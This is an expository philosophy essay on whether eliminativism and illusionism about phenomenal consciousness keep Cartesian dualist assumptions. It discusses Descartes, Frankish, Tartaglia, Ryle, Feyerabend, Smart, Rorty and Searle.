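# Eliminativism about Consciousness and the Charge That It Keeps Dualist Assumptions

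## The dualist picture, the denial of qualia and the charge

Eliminativism about consciousness is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, or that science should stop using the notion. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, what it is like to see red or be in pain. Most eliminativists are physicalists, who think that everything that exists is physical, and they see no room for felt qualities in a physical world. The best-known defender of eliminativism was the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024).

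Many philosophers find eliminativism absurd. A more interesting objection is that denying consciousness makes sense only to someone who already conceives of it as René Descartes did in the seventeenth century, as something no physical thing could have. Eliminativists reply that they borrow this conception only to reject it, and that the real heirs of Descartes are the philosophers who still believe in felt qualities. Both sides use his name loosely, so this section begins with what he held.

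### What Descartes held

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* credits Descartes with the modern version of the mind–body problem. That version combined three separate claims, one each about matter, mind and self-knowledge.

Descartes held that matter is nothing but extension, meaning length, breadth and depth. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644, translated from Latin into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2008), he argued for this by removing from the idea of a pebble everything it could lose while remaining a body. He removed hardness, because a melted or pulverised pebble is still a body; colour, because some stones are transparent; and weight, because fire weighs next to nothing and people still count it as bodily. He also removed heat and cold, which left only something that takes up space. He thought that all the variety in the material world comes from how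 the parts of this one kind of matter move.

On this view, the redness of a cherry is not in the cherry, and the pain in a wrist is not in the wrist. Descartes wrote in the first part of the *Principles* that we perceive colour and pain vividly and clearly when we regard them merely as sensations, but have no idea what sort of things they are when we regard them as things outside the mind.

Descartes held that mind is an entirely different kind of thing from body. He thought every substance has one principal attribute, which is extension for body and thought for mind. By "thought" he meant everything a person is aware of as happening within them, including sensation. So "I am walking, therefore I exist" is a bad inference if "walking" means moving one's legs, since the walker may be dreaming, but a good one if it means the awareness of walking. To show that mind and body are two things, rather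 than one thing with two attributes, Descartes argued from what he could conceive. He could clearly understand himself as a thinking thing without a body. He reasoned that God can bring about whatever a person clearly understands, so God could keep the mind in existence without the body. Things that God can separate are distinct, however closely he has joined them. The doctrine that mind and body are two kinds of thing is called substance dualism.

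The familiar picture of an immaterial mind containing colours and aches simplifies Descartes's view of sensation. He listed hunger, pain, colour and sound among the things that belong to the "close and intimate union" of mind and body rather than to either alone. He added that a mind could not have them simply by being a thinking thing.

Descartes held that the mind is better known than the body. He argued that if touching the earth gives me reason to think it exists, it gives me even better reason to think my mind exists, because I might seem to touch an earth that was not there. Later philosophers turned this into a general doctrine that each mind knows its own contents with certainty. In *Consciousness is not what it seems* (2025), Keith Frankish, the leading defender of eliminativism in its current form, calls this the Cartesian view of consciousness and rejects it. On this view, a person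 can be wrong about how things are, but never about how they seem.

Descartes may have rejected it as well. Paul (2018), in *Descartes's Anti-Transparency and the Need for Radical Doubt*, argues that textbooks are wrong to routinely attribute the doctrine to him. Descartes did hold that people are conscious of every thought they have. But on Paul's reading, this consciousness falls short of certain knowledge, and Descartes described people who are ignorant of their own beliefs and emotions even while attending to them. Ordinary introspection is mixed with perceptions of bodies, and people reach certainty only after a deliberate effort to doubt all bodies. If Paul is right, "Cartesian" in the present debate often labels a doctrine that Descartes opposed. This matters more to his reputation than to the argument, since people can be wrong to hold the doctrine whoever held it first.

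A philosopher can reject one of the three claims without rejecting the others. Someone who denies that souls exist rejects Descartes's claim about mind, but not necessarily his claims about matter or self-knowledge. The British philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, aims his version of the charge at what eliminativists assume about matter.

### The vocabulary of the modern debate

Few philosophers now defend souls, and the dispute has moved from whether there are nonphysical things to whether there are nonphysical properties. Ordinary examples are enough to introduce its terms.

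When someone stubs a toe, their nerves fire, they swear and hop, and they can say which toe it was. It also hurts. "Phenomenal consciousness" refers to the hurting, as distinct from the swearing and the reporting. In *Eliminativism about consciousness*, Irvine and Sprevak (2018) follow the philosopher Ned Block in distinguishing it from access consciousness, the capacity to hold information in mind, report it and use it to plan and act. Eliminativists about phenomenal consciousness can agree that people report their pains and act on them.

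Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experiences. A customer in a badly lit shop sees a dress that seems yellow. The shop assistant can convince her that the dress is white, but not that it doesn't seem yellow to her. That apparent yellowness is a quale. Philosophers use the word in a thin sense, for whatever makes an experience like something to have, and in a strong sense that adds four features. In the strong sense, the customer's quale is private, because nobody else can inspect it. It is intrinsic, because its character does not depend on its relations to anything else, such as whether she likes yellow. It is ineffable, because words cannot convey it. And she knows it directly, with no room for error. Frankish calls qualia in the strong sense "classic qualia" and those in the thin sense "diet qualia". The choice between the two matters because qualia are easier to deny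 when they are defined in the strong sense.

Property dualism is the view that there is one kind of thing, with two kinds of property. According to a property dualist, a person with a headache has a brain and no soul, but the brain has an achiness as well as a weight, a temperature and a pattern of electrical activity, and no list of its physical properties would include the achiness. "Physical" has a broad sense in this debate. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, counts as physical any property "either identical with or realized in microphysical properties", so digestion and traffic jams qualify. A reductive realist thinks that the ache exists and is itself a physical or functional state of the brain, much as lightning is an electrical discharge.

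The last example is the philosophical zombie, a creature that matches an ordinary person atom for atom but has no conscious experience. A zombie commuter would sip her coffee, grimace and say it is too bitter, yet there would be nothing it is like to be her. David Chalmers, the Australian philosopher who made the example famous, writes that "all is dark inside". The argument does not require that zombies exist. If one is even possible, the physical facts about a person do not settle whether she has phenomenal consciousness, so phenomenal consciousness must be something further. Descartes argued in a similar way that the mind is separate from the body. Both arguments go from conceiving one thing without another, to the possibility of one without the other, to their being distinct, but Descartes relied on God for the middle step.

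### Denying a thing and dropping a word

"Eliminativism" covers two positions that relate differently to Descartes. Irvine and Sprevak call them entity eliminativism, the claim that something does not exist, and discourse eliminativism, the claim that serious science should stop talking about it. A person can hold either without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but wanted physicists to keep using the concept as a memory aid for calculation. The psychologist B. F. Skinner accepted that inner states exist but thought them irrelevant to explaining behaviour.

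Elizabeth Irvine's own work is a present-day example of the second position. Consciousness researchers use measures that conflict. Forced-choice tests, in which a subject must guess whether a briefly flashed shape was there, often indicate that people saw things they insist they did not see. Free reports stay closer to what people say about themselves, but they shift with the way the experimenter asks. Irvine argues that no acceptable method decides between such measures, and that researchers would do better to name the specific capacity they are testing. Her argument doesn't depend on what felt qualities would have to be, or on whether they exist, so the charge of keeping dualist assumptions barely applies to it. From here on, "eliminativism" means the denial of existence unless otherwise stated.

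According to Irvine and Sprevak, denying that something exists requires a way of specifying what is in dispute that believers and deniers both accept, and an argument that nothing of that kind exists. Someone who says there are no ghosts, but uses "ghost" to mean a bedsheet on a washing line, has not contradicted anyone who believes in ghosts. So an eliminativist about consciousness must share some conception of it with the realist for the two to disagree.

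Whether a theory counts as denying consciousness also depends on how the parties describe consciousness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* makes a comparison with *élan vital*, the life force that some biologists once thought living things must contain. Given modern biology, one can say that *élan vital* turned out to be the set of properties that define life, or one can drop it as an imprecise concept. The article argues that the same is true of consciousness. On its reading, Chalmers recognises that reducing consciousness to functions and eliminating it are ultimately the same. This seems right about what exists, since reductionists and eliminativists list the same brain processes. It leaves open whether the word "pain", as people ordinarily use it, implies something that those processes lack.

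### Strong and weak illusionism

Frankish prefers the name "illusionism" for his view and explains it with an invented scientific puzzle. Suppose some people seem to move objects with their minds. Scientists could accept the power and revise physics to make room for it, accept it and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that nobody has the power and look for the trick. Frankish sorts theories of consciousness the same way and takes the third approach. He holds that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties but don't, and that a theory of consciousness should explain why they seem to.

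Weak illusionists hold that felt qualities exist but that introspection misleads people about some of their features, for instance by presenting them as private, intrinsic or ineffable. Strong illusionists hold that there are no felt qualities at all, physical or otherwise. In the case of the stubbed toe, both agree that introspection picks up something in the brain and misdescribes it. Weak illusionists think it is a real feel, while strong illusionists think it is what Frankish calls a quasi-phenomenal property, a physical property with nothing "feely" about it that introspection represents as a feel. Frankish notes that the weak view could equally be called weak realism, and it is in effect a version of reductive realism. He also doubts that it is stable, because he cannot see what feel is left without privacy, intrinsicness and ineffability. Whether a materialist can keep qualia depends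 on whether he is right about that. "Illusionism" below means the strong form.

Stated baldly, illusionism sounds like the claim that stubbed toes don't hurt. Irvine and Sprevak collect some reactions to it, including John Searle's that "no sane person" could deny the existence of feelings. Frankish answers that illusionists accept that people have the kind of experiences philosophers describe as phenomenal, but deny that the description is correct. He suggests that people can still talk about how things feel, much as a theatregoer can truthfully say that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking although there was no anguish on the stage.

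Frankish gives the same answer about zombies. If a zombie lacks only phenomenal consciousness in the strict sense, then illusionists must admit that we are all zombies, but they will not accept that all is dark inside. For Frankish, having an inner life consists in a kind of introspective self-awareness, and a zombie has exactly the same introspective mechanisms as a person. Someone who pictures the zombie as dark inside has unknowingly pictured a creature with different mechanisms. This answer is consistent, but it depends on an explanation of the illusion that, as Frankish admits, illusionists still have to supply.

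### Three claims that cannot all be true

The positions described so far line up around three claims.

1. Realism: experiences with felt qualities exist.
2. Physicalism: everything that exists is physical.
3. The incompatibility premise: felt qualities could not be physical.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If there are felt qualities and they could not be physical, then something non-physical exists and physicalism is false, as dualists accept. If there are felt qualities and everything is physical, then felt qualities are physical and the incompatibility premise is false, as reductive realists say. If everything is physical and felt qualities could not be, then there are no felt qualities, as eliminativists conclude. So dualists and eliminativists, who seem to be at opposite ends of the debate, both accept the incompatibility premise and disagree about which of the other two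 claims to reject.

In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, the British philosopher James Tartaglia says that anti-physicalists and illusionists have been right all along that there is no stable middle ground. He thinks we understand phenomenal red only by contrasting the redness of a flower with the redness the flower causes in us. Everyone can perceive the flower's red, but phenomenal red is available only to the person who introspects it. He therefore says that trying to show that the phenomenal and the physical are one thing conceived in two ways is rather like trying to show the same of a square and a circle.

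A reductive realist will question the comparison. "Square" and "circle" exclude each other because each specifies a shape. But "what this feels like" and "what these neurons are doing" may only be different, and it takes further argument to show that they exclude each other. Tartaglia replies that phenomenal concepts are rich. A person who attends to phenomenal red thinks of an inner array of colour quite unlike anything on a petal or in a brain, and if that is the conception, no brain state fits it. Much of the debate depends on which of them is right about the content of the ordinary concept.

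Tartaglia is an illusionist who also rejects physicalism. This is consistent with the triad, because resolving it requires giving up at least one claim, and a person may give up two.

The words "could not" matter in the incompatibility premise. If there are no felt qualities, then "no felt quality is physical" is trivially true, just as "no unicorn is overweight" is. An eliminativist who uses the premise to argue that there are no felt qualities needs the stronger claim that anything that counted as a felt quality would by its nature be nonphysical. Critics who complain of a Cartesian inheritance usually have this claim in mind.

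Critics understandably trace to Descartes the premise that felt qualities cannot be material. If matter has only extension and motion, then redness as felt, which is neither a shape nor a movement, cannot be material. Physicists no longer think that matter has only extension and motion, so an eliminativist today cannot argue for the premise that way. The usual modern support comes from the conceivability of zombies and from the apparent gap between any account of the brain and the feel of an experience. Critics and eliminativists disagree about whether those considerations would persuade anyone who did not already think of matter and mind roughly as Descartes did.

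Not all eliminativists need the premise at full strength. Frankish offers two arguments, and only the first assumes that phenomenal consciousness is non-physical. It adapts a line of thought that Chalmers states without endorsing. If causes unrelated to UFOs fully explain why people believe in UFOs, that is a reason to discount the belief. Similarly, by most accounts, physical causes fully explain what people say about their own consciousness, so what they say is not evidence of anything non-physical. The second argument is that when a property resists physical explanation, or appears only from one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is that it is illusory. This argument assumes only that felt qualities look anomalous, which a reductive realist may well grant, so it supports only the conclusion that they are probably illusory.

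Irvine and Sprevak construct an argument that does not rely on the strong definition of qualia. According to this argument, a quale's effects on a person are always mixed with the effects of memory, so no one can detect which quale she has, and we should not count something undetectable among the things that exist. They acknowledge that the argument is weakened by cases like looking at a mountain, where one seems able to tell the green of the grass from the grey of the rock at a single moment, without help from memory. Even so, the argument shows that one can deny felt qualities without first agreeing with the dualist about what they would have to be. The incompatibility premise is common among eliminativists, but anyone making the charge must show case by case that a given eliminativist relies on it.

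### Four things the charge could mean

Critics say that eliminativists "keep" or "inherit" a dualist assumption. This could mean that they believe in the thing dualists believe in, that they share a premise with dualists, that they use the dualist's concept, or that they accept the dualist's question.

The charge is plainly false if it means that eliminativists hold dualist beliefs. Physicalist eliminativists believe in neither a soul nor non-physical properties, and they deny more of what dualists affirm than anyone else in the debate. The counter-charge, that believers in qualia are the ones who keep dualist assumptions, is more plausible on this reading. Property dualists reject Descartes's immaterial substance but believe in non-physical properties, and Frankish argues that belief in directly known qualia brings with it what Dennett called the Cartesian theatre, an inner stage on which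 experience appears to an observer.

The charge is harder to dismiss when it rests on the incompatibility premise, which eliminativists share with dualists. Sharing a premise with an opponent is not a fault in itself. An atheist can agree with a believer that God, if there were one, would be all-powerful, and this doesn't make the atheist religious. But suppose a man stops believing in souls yet insists that nobody ever really makes a decision, because only a soul could do that. He took that idea from people who believed in souls, and when he gave up their doctrine he lost his reason for it. Those who press the charge think that eliminativists are in the same position about feeling. To establish this, they have to show that the incompatibility premise is false, or at least that the eliminativist has no support for it apart from the dualism he has rejected.

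An eliminativist can borrow a concept from dualists without asserting that anything falls under it. A historian who writes that there were no witches, for example, has to use the witch-hunters' concept of a witch. Frankish acknowledges that the notion of phenomenality is tightly bound up with dualist intuitions, and thinks scientists might be wiser to abandon it altogether. The eliminativist faces a different problem if only philosophers use this loaded concept, and people who say that a toe hurts do not. Showing that nothing fits the concept would then not show that toes don't hurt.

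Eliminativists may also inherit a question from dualism. Appleby (2013), in *Mind and Matter*, traces both the problem of consciousness and the problem of interpreting quantum mechanics to the same misguided Cartesian assumptions. Appleby observes that strict Cartesian dualists are now scarce, but holds that a weakened version of the Cartesian soul survives in modern philosophy and gives rise to the "problem of consciousness". Anyone persuaded of this will think that the answers "there is no such thing" and "it is something non-physical" are wrong in the same way, because both assume that there was a well-formed question about a special inner item.

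Illusionists ask how the brain produces the conviction that experiences have phenomenal properties, rather than how it produces such properties. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects, as Irvine and Sprevak report, that this new question is about as hard as the old one, and hard in the same way, because it still requires explaining how mere matter gives rise to something suitably like phenomenality.

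## Do materialists keep the dualist's vocabulary? Ryle, Feyerabend, Rorty and Searle

The charge that materialists think in Descartes's terms is older than the debate about qualia, and the philosophers who first made it disagreed about how to respond to it. Gilbert Ryle thought it showed that the mind–body problem was a muddle. Paul Feyerabend advised materialists to drop the mental vocabulary, and for some years Richard Rorty agreed with him. John Searle wanted materialists to stop explaining consciousness away.

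### Ryle and the improper question

In "Descartes' Myth", the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the official doctrine, which he traced chiefly to Descartes. It holds that every human being has a body that anyone can observe and a mind that only its owner can look into.

Ryle thought that dualists make a category mistake, which he illustrated with a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes that the university is one more building, when it is the way in which everything he has seen is organized. In Ryle's view, Descartes made the same mistake about minds in response to the new science of mechanics. Mechanics seemed to cover everything that happens in space, and Descartes could not believe that a person was only a complicated clock. So he kept the mechanic's framework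 of things, states and causes, but described minds as things that are not in space and whose workings are not motions.

Materialists say that only bodies exist, and idealists say that only minds do. Ryle thought both were answering an improper question, because both treat "there are minds" and "there are bodies" as rival entries on a single list. He compared the choice to asking whether a woman bought a left-hand and a right-hand glove or bought a pair of gloves. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett describes Ryle's book as an attempt to stop a pendulum that had swung for centuries between Descartes's dualism and Hobbes's materialism, with each side recognizing the other's error but making a corresponding one of its own.

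Crawford shows in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that Ryle was not a materialist, although textbooks often list him as one of the behaviourist sort, who define mental states as dispositions to behave. Ryle agreed with the Cartesians that nobody can describe a person's thinking and feeling "solely in the idioms of physics, chemistry and physiology". He only denied that we need a second idiom for hidden processes running alongside the physical ones. Ryle described his method as working out the "logical geography" of mental concepts, meaning which statements about minds follow from which others, and showing that the Cartesian picture leads to absurdities.

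An eliminativist about qualia seems to answer "no" to a question Ryle thought improper. But Ryle's treatment works best for things like vanity, intelligence or knowing how to swim, where the word can describe how a person behaves over time, and worst for sensations. Someone lying still with her eyes shut may see a green after-image and do nothing about it. One suggestion from Ryle's circle was that "I have toothache" is an avowal, a sophisticated sort of wince, rather than a report. Yet a dentist treats it as information, and the speaker may be lying. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who once held a Rylean view, recalls in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* that Ryle partly recognised this weakness. So Ryle's dismissal of the question is least convincing for felt qualities, the subject of the present dispute.

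### Feyerabend reads the identity backwards

In the 1950s Smart, the British philosopher U. T. Place and the Austrian-born Herbert Feigl defended the identity theory, which accepts that sensations are inner events and holds that they are brain processes. "Sensation" and "brain process" differ in meaning, but so do "lightning" and "electric discharge", and lightning is an electric discharge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* notes that Smart did not offer this as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. He thought that no experiment could decide between it and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes produce separate sensations that have no effects. He preferred the identity theory because it was simpler.

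Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher of science, argued in "Mental Events and the Brain" (1963) that the identity theory concedes the dualist's point. His argument starts from the statement a materialist would use to express the identity. Philosophers' stock example is "something is a pain if and only if it is a firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre, and their firing stands in for whatever physical process goes with pain.

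The statement that something is a pain if and only if it is a C-fibre firing implies that every pain is a C-fibre firing. Pains therefore have physical features, such as a place in the body and a duration in milliseconds, as the materialist wanted to say. But the statement also implies that every C-fibre firing is a pain, and so has whatever features belong to being a pain. If some of those features are non-physical, then, as Feyerabend put it, "some physical events" have "non-physical features". The materialist, who wanted to do without non-physical events, is then committed to non-physical features, a position now called property dualism.

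Feyerabend concluded that materialists should not say that pains are brain processes. They should develop their own account of human beings and either redefine the old mental words or drop them. The same advice makes sense for a doctor in a village where people think epileptics are possessed. If she tells them that possession is epilepsy, they may well conclude that epilepsy involves demons. She would do better to tell them that nobody is possessed. In *Addendum to Introduction*, David Rosenthal recalls suggesting in 1971 that such a view attracts people because, when materialists fail to account for what is distinctive about the mental, the trouble may lie with the mental and not with materialism.

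The argument depends on the step "if some of those are non-physical". Without it, the backwards reading is harmless, because a materialist can accept "some C-fibre firings hurt" as easily as "some electric discharges are bright". Feyerabend accepted the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he held, like many of his contemporaries, that common-sense mental notions are essentially non-physical, so any form of physicalism implies that there are no mental processes as common sense understands them. This is the incompatibility premise stated as a claim about what ordinary words mean.

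Feyerabend's argument is a clear example of what critics of eliminativism complain about. His materialist agrees with the dualist about what "pain" means and disagrees only about whether there is any. Whether that is a fault depends on whether they are right about the meaning. If ordinary speakers do mean something non-physical by "pain", Feyerabend took the premise from common sense, not from Descartes, and a materialist is entitled to say that common sense is wrong. If ordinary speakers don't mean that, his materialist has denied only a philosophers' notion of pain.

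Feyerabend may not have been recommending eliminativism. Jamie Shaw argues in *Feyerabend Never Was an Eliminative Materialist* (2021) that the label is a mistake, and Closer To Truth's *Feyerabend's Revisable, Disposable Mind* describes his aim as methodological. On this reading, he wanted to show that people's certainty about their own sensations does not protect their concepts from revision, and his later pluralism kept him from giving the language of science exclusive authority. The 1963 argument fits this reading well enough, since someone who doesn't believe in materialism can still accept that if it is true, common sense is mistaken about the mind.

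### Smart's neutral words

Smart had seen the same difficulty four years before Feyerabend's paper, and his version doesn't depend on reading the identity claim backwards. If the professor of anatomy is also the dean of the medical school, they are one person, but being the professor is a different property from being the dean. That is why a visitor could know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does. The identity theorist says that pains and brain processes are likewise one thing, and that scientists had to discover this. So people must have been picking out their pains by some property other than the neural ones. *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties* (Lubow, 1977) quotes Smart's admission that there is an inclination to say this is "an irreducible, emergent, introspectible property". If it is, materialism is false.

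Smart replied that the property is topic-neutral. He borrowed the term from Ryle, who had used it for words such as "if", "not" and "because". Anyone who overheard only those words could not tell whether the speakers were discussing geology or theology. Smart used it more narrowly, for words that leave open whether dualists or physicalists are right, such as "going on", "intermittent" and "waxing". On his analysis, a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in her that is like what goes on when her eyes are open, she is awake and there is an orange in front of her in good light. Her report leaves open whether this is an event in a soul or in a brain, so scientists can then find out that it is a brain event.

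This blocks the backwards reading. The identity does give the brain event a feature, but only that of resembling what happens when someone sees an orange, and a brain event can have that feature. The reply also deals with the objection that nothing in the brain is orange. Smart compared after-images to the average plumber, who does not exist although people can say true things about him. The *having* of an after-image does exist, but it is a brain process and is not orange. Smart was a realist about experiences, but he rejected the inner coloured items that many dualists had thought experiences were made of.

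Chalmers objects that the phrase "something going on" is either too broad, since a person's heart is also pumping whenever she sees an orange, or too narrow, since restricting it to experiences uses the notion that Smart was trying to analyse. Smart answers that her heart pumps at other times too, and that the analysis concerns what *typically* goes on when someone sees an orange. This answers the heart example, but it is less clear that it deals with the early stages of visual processing, which do typically occur when someone sees an orange and which might, for all the analysis implies, occur without her being aware of anything. Rosenthal objects that if the properties of experience are neither mental nor physical, then whatever was distinctively mental about them has gone. Smart replies that a neutral property can be both mental and physical, just as arithmetic can be done in the head or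 on a machine.

Lubow reports that Smart once abandoned the identity theory for what he called "a more Feyerabendian position" because he could not answer critics. He later returned to the identity theory and blamed the lapse on mental exhaustion.

Lubow thinks the objection has been given too much respect, and he sees no reason why a materialist may not use words like "pain" and "nausea" as they stand. A materialist of Smart's or Feigl's kind might reject a word because it stands for something that nobody could check publicly, or because it implies a property that no future physics could explain. The first reason doesn't apply to "pain", since "Morphine is an effective pain-killer" is about as well confirmed as anything in medicine. The second assumes that pain is beyond physical explanation, which critics had asserted but which is the point in dispute. Lubow makes a similar reply to the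 American philosopher Jerome Shaffer, who argued that people notice features of their sensations without noticing anything physical, so the features must be non-physical. Lubow replies that a person can notice a red-haired man in a crowded room without noticing that anyone there has a wooden leg, even if the red-haired man has one.

Lubow guesses that the mistake goes back to a standard used by the logical positivists, not to Descartes. Between the wars, the positivists wanted one public language for all the sciences, and at one stage they counted a term as physical only if scientists needed it to describe lifeless nature. "Pain" isn't a physical term by that standard. Lubow suspects that later philosophers took over the standard and forgot its origin. If so, at least some of the opposition between "mental" and "physical" in twentieth-century philosophy comes from materialists. He doesn't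 claim to have shown that pain *is* physical, and he calls the result a stand-off, which seems fair. But he has shown that a materialist can go on talking about pain until somebody gives her a reason to stop.

### Rorty makes sensations disappear

In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), Rorty tried to combine Feyerabend's advice with Smart's theory. He discussed only sensations, because thoughts would have raised separate problems about meaning. He asked whether it even makes sense to predict that neuroscientists will find sensations to be brain processes, without making that prediction himself. Many philosophers said the prediction doesn't make sense, because a pain can be nagging and a neural event cannot. Rorty answered that such judgements reflect how people currently talk, and that they become out of date if scientific results change how people talk.

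Rorty modelled his theory on the disappearance of demons. People once explained certain illnesses by demons and now explain them by hallucination and infection. They now say that there are no demons and that what people used to call demons were hallucinations, so they don't expect hallucinations to have horns or malice. In the same way, Rorty argued, "what people now call 'sensations'" are identical with certain brain processes. A later generation might learn to report that its C-fibres were firing as directly and unreflectively as people now say that something hurts, without losing anything it needed. Because this future vocabulary would not include sensations, brain processes would not need to have the features now attributed to them. *Mind-Body Identity and Eliminative Materialism* (2022) presents the theory as an attempt to hold an identity theory without running into the irreducible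 properties that had troubled Smart.

One difficulty was whether a person has the final say about her own pain. Kurt Baier, another critic of Smart, asked in 1962 what happens when a brain scientist's readings conflict with what she says. Smart thought such a clash unlikely, and added that even sincere reports of immediate experience are not absolutely beyond correction. Rorty needs a stronger claim, since he thinks neurologists might come to overrule sufferers routinely. But researchers can only learn which brain process goes with pain by relying on what people tell them. As C. V. Borst pointed out in 1970, the more they doubt such reports, the harder it is to see how they could have established the correlations.

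Rorty's comparison with demons is the weakest part of his theory. People brought in demons to explain things such as fits and voices, and the fits and voices remained when a better explanation replaced the demons. Pain seems to be like the fits and voices, since it is what the doctor wants to explain. If people stopped using the word "pain", their stubbed toes would presumably still throb. And if a future speaker's phrase "my C-fibres are firing" came to convey how unpleasant the throbbing is, it would be a new way of saying "I am in pain", and Rorty would be left with the ordinary identity theory.

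Eliminativists have an answer to the first half of this. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested in 1956 that people's conception of their own minds is a primitive theory inherited from their culture, not a direct reading of what is there. If he was right, even "it throbs" is partly theory. But a description can be theory-laden without being empty, and Sellars himself thought the inherited framework was correct.

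Readers also found Rorty's claim unclear. He seemed to say both that sensations do not exist and that they exist and are brain processes. James Cornman, who coined the term "eliminative materialism" in 1968, read him as saying that "sensation" refers to brain processes in the way that "Zeus's thunderbolts" refers to electrical discharges. William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that the word either refers to nothing, as "demon" does, or refers to something people had misunderstood, as "light" did before anyone knew about electromagnetic waves, but cannot do both. W. V. O. Quine had already suggested in 1960 that there was no real difference between the two outcomes.

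The difference between eliminating a concept and revising it matters to the charge of inherited dualism. When physicists found that light was an electromagnetic wave, people gave up many beliefs about light but still believed that it existed. Someone who thinks we must abandon "pain" as we abandoned "demon" has to explain why we can't keep it as we kept "light". The usual reason is the incompatibility premise, which says that if something is physical, it is not a pain. *Eliminative Materialism Reconsidered* (1978) attributes the appeal of eliminativism to the questions it removes, since nobody need worry about the essential properties of mental entities if there are none. But to choose elimination over revision, the eliminativist must already have an opinion about those properties.

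By 1979 Rorty had given up both the reductive and the eliminative theories. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* he imagined the Antipodeans, a race whose neurology had developed before their psychology. They report the states of their nerves where human beings report feelings, and when a child goes near a hot stove its mother cries out that it will stimulate its C-fibres. Philosophers from Earth quarrel about whether the Antipodeans have sensations. Rorty thought that nothing could settle the quarrel and that the answer made no difference. In a passage used as the epigraph to *After Metaphysics*, an essay on his eliminativism, he calls the two theories "merely awkward attempts" to put our reaction to such beings into philosophical jargon, and concludes that "they should both be abandoned". He continued to call himself a physicalist. In effect he had left Feyerabend's position for something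 closer to Ryle's, and had come to regard his own earlier denial of sensations as an answer to a badly framed question.

### Searle and the mistake of counting

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle agreed with Ryle that dualists and materialists share a mistaken vocabulary, but unlike Ryle he was sure that conscious states are real inner events with a character of their own.

*Slouching Towards Dualism*, Sosa's (2001) critical review, quotes Searle's central passages. Searle says that dualists and monists both asked how many kinds of things and properties there are. Dualists counted two and monists counted one, but "the real mistake was to start counting at all". He argues that both sides assumed that "mental" implies "nonphysical" and that "physical" implies "nonmental", an assumption he calls conceptual dualism. Other philosophers use that phrase for the milder view that people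 have two kinds of concept for what may be a single property. So it is clearer to say that Searle was attacking a wide form of the incompatibility premise, which covers beliefs and desires as well as feelings.

Searle argued that materialism was "really a form of dualism", even "the finest flower of dualism", because materialists accept the dualist's most important claim. They usually do so without having thought about it, and must then conclude that nothing is mental in the ordinary sense of the word. But people obviously have pains, so materialists must either deny this or redefine "pain" as something physical, such as a disposition to behave in certain ways or the running of a program. Someone then objects that the theory has left out the mind, its defenders make what Searle calls "desperate maneuvers" to save it, and another theory replaces it and meets the same objection. Searle compared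 the recent history of the subject to a compulsive neurosis.

Searle rejected that claim, so he could keep the other two in the inconsistent triad, that conscious states exist and that they are physical. On his view, consciousness is a feature of the brain as liquidity is a feature of water. No single molecule is liquid, but many molecules rolling over one another are. Conscious states are features of the whole brain, caused by processes among neurons, and they evolved in animals as digestion did. Searle called this view biological naturalism. He also doubted that "physical" marks an interesting contrast. If it applies to everything made up of particles, then it applies to everything, including interest rates, points scored in football games and pains.

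Searle's diagnosis fits Feyerabend very well, since he held that the ordinary notion of pain excludes the physical. It fits materialists in general less well. Smart devised his topic-neutral analysis to deny that "mental" implies "nonphysical". Searle would reply that the analysis leaves out what pain is like, and he may be right. But that would mean only that Smart gave a bad account of pain, which someone with no Cartesian assumptions could also do.

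### Is Searle a property dualist?

Searle's critics say that he kept more of the dualist picture than anyone he criticised. He insists that conscious states are irreducible, that they exist only as somebody's experiences, and that no other natural phenomenon has this feature. Sosa points out that this sorts the world into two groups, whatever one calls them. He asks on what basis an irreducibly subjective property would still count as physical.

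Searle's defence is that the irreducibility is trivial. When scientists reduced heat to the motion of molecules, he says, they set aside how heat feels and redefined the word to mean what causes the feeling. They could likewise redefine consciousness as its neural causes, but this would be pointless because the feeling is what interests people about consciousness. Consciousness has no separate reality behind its appearance, as heat does, because "the appearance is the reality". He concludes that irreducibility reflects a decision about definitions and has no bearing on what the world contains.

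Sosa finds this oddly unlike Searle, who is usually a blunt realist. He replies that redefining the word "consciousness" does not redefine consciousness itself. The example of heat also works against Searle. Physicists explained heat by leaving the feeling of heat unexplained, so the dualist can count that feeling as one more thing that resists reduction. Digestion, to which Searle often compares consciousness, leaves nothing similar unexplained once a biologist has described what the stomach and the enzymes do.

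Searle's claim that appearance and reality coincide in consciousness is very close to what Frankish calls the Cartesian view of consciousness. So Searle dropped the opposition between mental and physical but kept the doctrine about self-knowledge, which illusionists regard as the more damaging of the two dualist assumptions.

Paul Churchland, a leading eliminativist about beliefs, attacked Searle's book from the materialist side in the London Review of Books in 1994. He argued that Searle's case for irreducibility rested on a familiar fallacy. John knows his mental states by introspection but not his brain states, and it doesn't follow that they are different states. Similarly, John may know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, though they are the same drug. Searle had said that his point concerned what exists and not how anyone knows about it. Churchland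 replied that, in that case, Searle's premise that first-person features differ from third-person features merely restates his conclusion. One reader, William Dowling, wrote in to defend Searle, saying that after physicists have fully explained a sunset, his consciousness of it still needs explaining. Churchland's review already contained an answer to this. Physics also leaves out the effects of temperature on Peru's gross national product, because explaining those takes a further theory, and explaining consciousness takes a theory of the brain that scientists have only begun to build.

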